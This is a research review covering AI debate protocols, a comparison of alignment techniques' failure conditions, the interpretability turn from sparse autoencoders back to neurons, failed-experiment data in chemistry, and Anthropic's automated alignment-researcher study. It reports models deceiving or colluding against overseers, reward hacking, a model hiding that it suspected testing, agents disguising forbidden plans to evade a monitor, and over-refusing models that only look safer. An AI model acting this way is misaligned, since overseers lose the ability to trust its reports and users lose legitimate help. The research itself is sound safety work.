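Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. An honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. So the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell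 the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build a convincing version for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will probably have several false subclaims to build on.

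Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano named it and showed that people could exploit it in ordinary language. They also specified that a judge could still trust only arguments short enough that checking steps at random would find any mistake, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong.

### Two ways around the problem

Later papers worked on both cases. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a form of debate in which the debaters write out the whole argument, which is practical only if the argument is fairly short. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) dealt with robust arguments.

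In their version, a debater called Alice splits a claim into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The further off Bob's estimate was, the larger Alice's reward, provided she chose the right direction.

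Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only pick one at random, and it will probably be true. Bob's estimate is then off by just ten percentage points, so Alice earns little and no longer benefits from making an argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can make good enough estimates with computing power comparable to Alice's if each split produces only a few subclaims. With q subclaims, Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

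An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one.

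An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version explains it in a footnote. Anyone who built on the old definition can therefore see what to check.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, then found a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can choose a subclaim to examine. If Alice cites two-thirds of the studies and her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those she cites must be bad, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by choosing one at random.

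The saving grows with the size of the argument. If each of 99 studies rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in each debate, so about 300 debates give him a 99% chance of catching Alice. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, which holds only on average, this one holds for every question.

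Arguments that need every step to be true do not benefit. If a dishonest debater divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into a thousand ranges, ρ is 1,000, and Bob wins by pointing this out. But a correct proof with a thousand necessary steps is equally sensitive. Alice could arrange the proof as ten levels of two-way splits, each with a ρ of 2, but Bob would then need on the order of 2^10 debates, or about as many as there are steps.

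Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. This barrier result identifies the assumption researchers have to drop to make further progress. These results are all theoretical, so they do not show that training real AI systems this way would make them honest.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

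The work on ELK and debate records the failures of one approach at a time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different approaches fail under the same conditions. Ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single safeguard, if they always fail together.

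Dung and Mai considered seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers will not pay for the technique or accept weaker performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Spillover:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
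- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique could fail under that condition:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
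| Training on AI ratings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker AI or people supervising stronger AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Scientist AI", which explains but does not pursue goals | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
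| Iterated amplification, where people split tasks among AIs and train on the results | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques require few resources but share nearly all their weaknesses, so using all three gives a developer less protection than three independent techniques would. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with changes to internal representations, because only poor generalisation would clearly make both fail. But if debate requires too many resources, the other technique's low requirements will not make up for it, and the combination will not guard against early deception.

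The table does not show how likely any failure is. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, so a 2% risk and a 90% risk would both appear as "yes". They filled in the cells mainly by reasoning from earlier research, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. Their text also contradicts the table in places. For example, they warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a weakness.

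A one-word verdict also leaves out some important conditions. Dung and Mai answer "no" to whether debate has the deception problem, citing a proof that honest strategies succeed. The proof applies to the 2024 form of debate, in which the debaters write out the whole argument. Someone who saw only the "no" could rely on it for a kind of debate that the proof does not cover.

### The same few bad ideas

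The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. If so, a list of those ideas with their counterexamples would help newcomers move on sooner. Many entries to the ELK contest were alike, which gives his claim some support. But experienced researchers also converge, and the ideas they share are not always bad. The most common idea in the contest was good enough to win prizes, and Victoria Krakovna, who keeps the list of specification gaming examples, was on one of the teams that proposed it.

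One reply to this kind of criticism is that the field drops ideas for lack of a guarantee that they will work, even though nobody has shown that they must fail. Perhaps no idea can meet that standard, which would leave researchers with a collection of half-developed ones. Defenders of quick rejection answer that one failure usually represents a whole class of failures. They argue that a new field is bound to bring surprises, so a strategy that breaks at the first one will probably fail, even if the particular example is unlikely. They would leave an unpromising idea to the one or two people who want to look more closely.

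ARC's game rejects a strategy if it fails in any possible case. That makes sense when researchers want a method that always works, but one possible failure is a poor reason to give up on a method that might work well enough in practice. Christiano and colleagues wrote that even some of the simplest approaches to ELK had not been thoroughly explored and would probably have a role in a practical attempt.

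A record of the simplest ELK strategy should therefore state that the strategy fails in a possible case, and that the counterexample does not show how often real models behave that way. To measure this, the record could propose an experiment in which researchers train a reporter on simple scenes, then question it about scenes where they have tampered with the camera. If its answers usually revealed the tampering, the strategy would deserve more work despite the counterexample.

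## Interpretability: sparse autoencoders set aside, single neurons taken up again

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading a model's internal activity, could help detect users who mean harm. The tool did worse than a much simpler method, and the team set aside its basic research on sparse autoencoders. By late 2026 other researchers were arguing that the tool had mostly addressed a problem that had been misunderstood.

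### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the current list, then changes the list in proportion to that number. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing.

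Many neurons did not seem to represent a single concept. Anthropic (2023) called them polysemantic and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

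A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's list of numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. If x is the model's list, the SAE computes the strengths of the features as:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

The function g sets weak or negative values to zero. The SAE then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's strength by that feature's own list of numbers and adding up the results. Training adjusts W, b, c and these lists until the rebuilt x is close to the original and only a few features are active. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "mentions of living rooms".

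### Looking for harmful intent

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's features against the truth. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how closely they rebuilt x, which is weak evidence that the features are useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore based DeepMind's test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 out-of-distribution ones. Both sets contained harmful and harmless requests, some of them misleading on the surface, but the test set came from different sources, and its misleading requests were disguised in different ways.

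The baseline was a linear probe, a single threshold unit like the one in Rosenblatt's perceptron, with the model's list of numbers as its inputs. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features to avoid these patterns and so do better on new kinds of prompt.

The probes built on SAE features did worse than the linear probe. The team scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could fit it, but its performance dropped distinctly on the new prompts.

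The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had not trained them on real chatbot conversations. Extra training on such conversations closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations worked about as well, and several other variations made no clear difference. These results make poor tuning a less likely explanation, although the researchers thought their measurements might be too noisy to show small improvements.

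They also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt version of the activity, to see whether the SAE was discarding something important:

| | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of linear probe on the original activity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss in score with the original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss in score after extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

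What the SAE discarded hardly mattered on familiar prompts, but it mattered on new ones.

The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt was a question-mark detector. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. The linear probe also benefited from the clean-up, so comparing its results with those of the SAEs understates what the SAEs contributed.

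The test was also limited because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left the SAEs almost no room to do better. One of the researchers later wrote that a close second would have been good enough, but that the gap was large enough to be a bad sign.

Smith and colleagues listed possible causes and guessed that several applied at once. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAEs may have learned blurred versions of the right concepts, or missed some altogether. Their features may also capture accidental patterns as readily as real ones. Better training could fix blurred or missing concepts, but if the first explanation is right, SAEs may be unsuited to the task.

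### More than a hundred other tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They looked for conditions in which ordinary probes struggle: few examples, a lopsided mix of yes and no, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The study is not fully independent of the DeepMind test, because two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both.

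Where possible, they chose a method as a practitioner would, by picking whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data. They then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the list, which brought no meaningful average improvement. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data is unfamiliar, so in those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with one standard method. The SAE probe did not perform better there either.

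In one failure, a feature that recognised the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature was closer to a detector of the English phrase than of the concept it was named after.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAEs when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% after they built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They accept that more tuning might improve the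 SAE probes, but think the baselines deserve equal effort.

### A forum post and a conference paper

The DeepMind team published its test on a forum, in a collection of short pieces that it did not consider a good fit for a paper. In an earlier collection, published when larger and better SAEs were still its main goal, the team asked readers to treat the contents like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes similar collections in *Circuits Updates*. In the October 2026 edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that some items are minor points the team is unlikely ever to write a paper about.

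A post like this takes less work than a paper, and it let the DeepMind team explain a decision as well as a result. The researchers wrote that they were turning to other topics and that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. They did not think SAEs were useless. A single failed task would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported failures at about the same time. They said they would return to SAEs if they found an important and tractable question, or if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems.

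LessWrong's curators featured the post, partly for reporting negative results without overstating them, but that recognition may count for little outside the forum. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative result at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noted in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that other methods often outperform SAEs, they cited the ICML paper and one other, but not the forum post.

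### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly split a model's activity into understandable parts, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the result was evidence against the broader idea that classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A fairer test would let people read the features' names and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something like this on three tasks, using an AI model to rank the features. The method helped on two of them, but by much less than the SAE probes had lost on the new data.

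One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the decision rested on several failed applications, the known faults of SAEs and the lack of convincing successes. The researcher argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find a use for them. Both sides largely agreed that SAEs remain useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model or a dataset. The DeepMind test does not cover that use, because the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

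### What people did next

Other researchers kept working on SAEs, and some looked for the cause of the failures. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines whether SAEs fail because of the features they have learned or because of the step that determines which features are active. It also finds that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to unusually large values in the model's activity. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAEs for a different purpose, to recognise inputs that are unfamiliar to a model.

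The gap also appeared with images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier scored 0.998 on data it had seen, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of SAE scored 0.897 and 0.752. The methods did not use labels to the same extent, so this is weaker evidence than the DeepMind test.

Linear probes may be less dependable than DeepMind's score suggests. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a paper on why probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise, though it also cites one on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini models.

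Kantamneni moved to Anthropic and helped lead work on a replacement for SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Like an SAE, the method rebuilds the activations, but it uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

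### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues found a fault in the comparisons that had favoured SAEs over neurons. They were tracing circuits, the sets of internal parts that produce a particular behaviour. Neurons compute their activations, and a matrix then mixes these into the output of that part of the layer. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with this output rather than with the activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then accounted almost perfectly for how a Llama model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

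Some of these neurons had clear roles. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used a group of neurons associated with Texas. When the researchers suppressed that group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found some of that evidence in 2019, when a car detector in an image model appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

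Cammarata also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

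Neurons can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than they do if researchers examine only what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds both to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to text about John, the Gospel author. In both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

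A description of a neuron or an SAE feature can be plausible even if the neuron or feature means nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods, including SAEs and probes, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, therefore tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

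Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable, that is far too many for a person to read. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that outsiders can't check whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished architectures.

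Neurons have not clearly passed the kind of test that SAEs failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons have the advantage of needing no labels or extra training.

### Did researchers leave neurons too early?

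Results from 2023 gave researchers good reason to try alternatives to single neurons. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median SAE feature scored 12. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

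Those figures described particular models, studied with the tools of the time, but many researchers took them as a fact about neural networks in general, much as readers of *Perceptrons* had applied its theorems too broadly. Anthropic had already found a sign that architecture mattered. Changing the function a model's neurons apply raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, though the change may have hidden other features. Models and tools have since improved, and AI agents can now run many experiments on neurons. Cammarata's retrained image model suggests that architecture explains much of the difference, but nobody has separated the effects of architecture and better tools as cleanly for language models.

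Trying SAEs was therefore reasonable, and the clearer mistake was to stop using neurons as a baseline. Arora and colleagues note that recent work on circuits had not compared its methods with neuron activations, so nobody knew how much SAEs added. The comparison requires no second network, and repeating it on each new generation of models could have revealed the change sooner. It is still unclear whether neurons will prove the better choice. The planned next step after the 23-model study is to test the 90% estimate.

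### The DeepMind finding as an entry

The DeepMind post is thousands of words long. A researcher deciding whether to try SAEs for a similar task could start with a much shorter entry, like the one below. Its condition for reopening the question is more specific than the team's, because people can disagree about what counts as "significant progress".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Probes on a few SAE features detect harmful intent in new kinds of prompt better than ordinary linear probes do. |
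| Source and date | Google DeepMind, forum post, 2025 |
| Conditions | Chat version of Gemma 2 9B, layer 20; 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples; SAEs with and without extra training on chats |
| Baseline | Linear probe on the model's original activity |
| Result | Not supported. The linear probe scored 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. SAE probes with enough features did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Extra training closed about half the gap. |
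| Possible causes | Harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts; the SAEs blurred or missed relevant concepts; their features also captured accidental patterns. The test did not separate these. |
| Not tested | Discovering unexpected behaviour; letting people remove irrelevant features; other models |
| Related evidence | Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAE probes on 113 other tasks. |
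| What would reopen the question | With equal tuning, an SAE probe matches the linear probe on these examples, or beats it on a harder set where the linear probe often fails. |

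## Records read by machines: failed chemical reactions and automated alignment researchers

Nobody could read thousands of entries, even if each were as short as the one for the DeepMind test. NASA's managers struggled with about 900 lessons. Software can read far more, including records too dull for people to read, and chemists were already using it this way in 2016.

### A decade of laboratory notebooks

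Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania grows crystals that combine metals with organic molecules. Norquist told the college that a paper on five new compounds describes five reactions, though the work may have taken a hundred, and the other 95 stay in the notebooks.

*Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, 2016) trained a model on these notebooks. The data covered nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures, each described by almost 300 properties, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The model learned which conditions produce crystals, then recommended conditions for new combinations of ingredients. Its recommendations produced crystals in 89% of tests, compared with 78% when the chemists relied on their own judgement. ChemistryViews reports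 that the model's success rate did not depend on how closely the new ingredients resembled the old ones, so it was probably doing more than repeating conditions that had worked for similar ingredients.

The researchers also turned the model into a flowchart that people could follow, and drew three hypotheses from it. One was that chemists should pay attention to the other ingredients, particularly sodium, when the charge in the organic ingredient shifts little in an electric field.

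Schrier and Norquist point out in *After the Paper* that a model trained almost entirely on successes can't predict which conditions will fail. But the 11-point difference in the 2016 test doesn't measure how much the failures helped, because the test compared a model with chemists, not with a model trained without failures. Another team tested the value of failures more directly, using data on four common reactions. They increased the experimental error, reduced the amount of data or removed the negative results. ChemistryViews reports that the added error mattered least, while the effect of lacking negative results was "fundamental".

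### When recorded failures mislead

Norquist's group later found that its notebooks were a poor guide to reactions unlike those its chemists usually ran. Over three years, students had run 557 reactions of one type, nearly all at the acidity used in the first published report. For *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues ran 548 experiments with random acidities and random amounts of the organic ingredient. They then trained one model on 467 reactions from the notebooks, including failures, and another on 370 of the random experiments.

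On 110 new experiments, the model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time and the notebook model 69%. They disagreed about 23 experiments, all of which the notebook model predicted would fail, but 16 of them worked. The notebook model would have missed two of the seven new compounds that the test could have revealed. The test favoured the model trained on random reactions, because the test experiments were random too, but chemists looking for new compounds also have to leave familiar conditions.

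In this case, software abandoned options prematurely. The notebooks were an honest record of the failures, but the students had tried such a narrow range of conditions that the model underestimated the chance of success under others. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding impossible or impractical ones, and choosing some experiments at random from the rest.

A drug company's recent work shows why a failure should be recorded with its conditions. Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, studied a reaction that drug chemists often use to join two molecules. They combined 11,300 new experiments with published ones to get about 27,500, and counted a yield above 10% as a success. They chose 11 pairs of molecules that had previously failed to react. For each pair, their model ranked 1,092 combinations of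 catalyst, base and solvent. The chemists tried the top four, and ten of the 11 pairs reacted.

Three of the pairs had each failed under 24 sets of conditions. Six had failed under only one, so a second sensible attempt might have made some of them react without a model. But an entry with only "these two molecules do not react" would have been wrong for ten of the 11 pairs. Neves and colleagues also found that a dataset's variety was usually a better guide than its size to how well a model would handle unfamiliar reactions.

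Failures may be most useful when successes are scarce. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, trained a model to predict reaction products. With 22 successful examples, training on successes alone did not improve the model, which got 54.9% of the test reactions right. A method that also used 748 failures reached 58.6%. With 220 successes, training on successes alone did better (68.5%) than the method that added failures (63.2%). The failures in this test came from calculations rather than a laboratory. On a second dataset, from real experiments, failures helped a little whether successes were scarce or plentiful.

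Chemists still have too few records of failed reactions. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a review, says that reaction datasets systematically leave out failed attempts. Mara Graziani, who led the work with Toniato, said in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* that few venues will publish them. Notebooks are an imperfect substitute. Schrier and Norquist admit that chemists miss things they should observe and don't write down everything they do observe.

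### Five agents and a shared forum

AI agents can record each attempt as part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) tested whether agents could find ways to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

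Four other agents first surveyed earlier research. For each published method, they wrote a recipe and noted when it would or would not help. The five agents then repeated this cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper giving its reasoning, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results.
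3. Two automated monitors check the code. One looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The other rejects the paper if it doesn't match the code or omits something a reader would need to repeat the run.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sends it to a separate evaluator.
5. It posts the score and code to a forum that all five agents can read, with the paper unchanged.

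The paper is fixed before the agent sees any result, as in human preregistration, so a disappointing method gets the same write-up as a successful one. Most of the reasons people give for not reporting failures do not apply to the agents, which have no careers to protect and no journal to persuade. They also cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers.

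The agents need these records even for their own work. Each cycle starts a new session, and an agent's only private memory of earlier sessions is a file listing what it tried and how each attempt scored.

### How the study scored a method

Each fault had three to five tests, with 1 as the perfect score. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

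share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 64%, 27% and 8% of the gap on three tests, its overall score is 24%, although the ordinary average is 33%. If it makes no progress on one test, its overall score is zero, so the agents had to improve on every test.

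A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. For all ten faults, the winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The share of the gap closed by the best method for each fault ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. Each of these best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Their scores are somewhat inflated by luck, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results.

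The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so some of the agents' advantage may have come from learning from failed attempts.

### Removing the forum

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the system missing:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
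|---|---|
| Forum, internet and literature review | 23.3% |
| Internet and literature review, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature review, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum, no internet or literature review | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points. Among the agents without internet access, having no literature review lowered it by nearly nine. These differences suggest that shared records help, but each figure comes from a single run. When Chen and colleagues repeated a run under the same conditions, the results varied by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access appeared to raise the score by six points, about as much as removing the forum lowered it. There is no obvious reason why losing the internet would help, so both differences may be due to chance.

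Even a reliable difference would not show that recorded failures were useful, because the forum also held successes, with their code and a leaderboard, and an agent could have benefited just by copying the best method so far. A better test would let some teams see every result and others only the results that set a new record. At $4 per agent per hour, a 48-hour run with five agents costs about $960, so 20 runs would cost less than $20,000, plus the computing needed to train and test the small models.

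### What the failed methods revealed

Some other experiments in the study show what people can learn from a large collection of failures. In one, the agents could correct sycophancy only by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. They could build their own examples and proposed more methods than in any comparison run, but the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. When the agents could also train the model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" version of itself gives to each possible next word, they closed 18.7%. Without the restriction, the best method closed 26.4%.

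Bad settings are a less likely explanation for the poor result after more than 150 attempts, though all the attempts came from one run on one small model. Human researchers would rarely have the time or patience to produce such a thorough negative result.

In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to correct ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted version scored about 22 out of 100 for safety, while one that failed the checks scored 48. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too many harmless requests. The next team would not learn from a list of only the accepted methods that a model can look much safer just by refusing more.

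A record like this can mislead when its scores come from a single test. Chen and colleagues had agents work against one test for prompt injection. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but on two similar tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. A forum that recorded only the original score would have listed the method as a success.

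Problems such as eliciting latent knowledge have no agreed test, so agents working on them could not post scores to a forum. They could post arguments and counterexamples, but somebody would have to judge those.

The agents' own reports also need checking. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of these attempts became a winning method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

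### Convergence on one approach

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant research literature. The leaderboard may also contribute by drawing every agent towards the current winner.

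In an earlier study with a similar forum, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to prevent such convergence. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says each of the nine agents received a slightly different, deliberately vague starting prompt so that they would not all pursue nearly identical ideas.

In the newer study, giving agents different starting ideas did not keep their methods varied for long. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families. They measured variety on a scale from 0, when all recent methods belong to one family, to 3, when all eight are equally common. Teams whose five agents each received a different human idea began at 1.9, and teams whose agents shared one idea began at 1.5. The difference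 disappeared within about 20 methods, and both kinds of team were near 0.4 in the second half of the runs. Neither did better than teams that received no human ideas.

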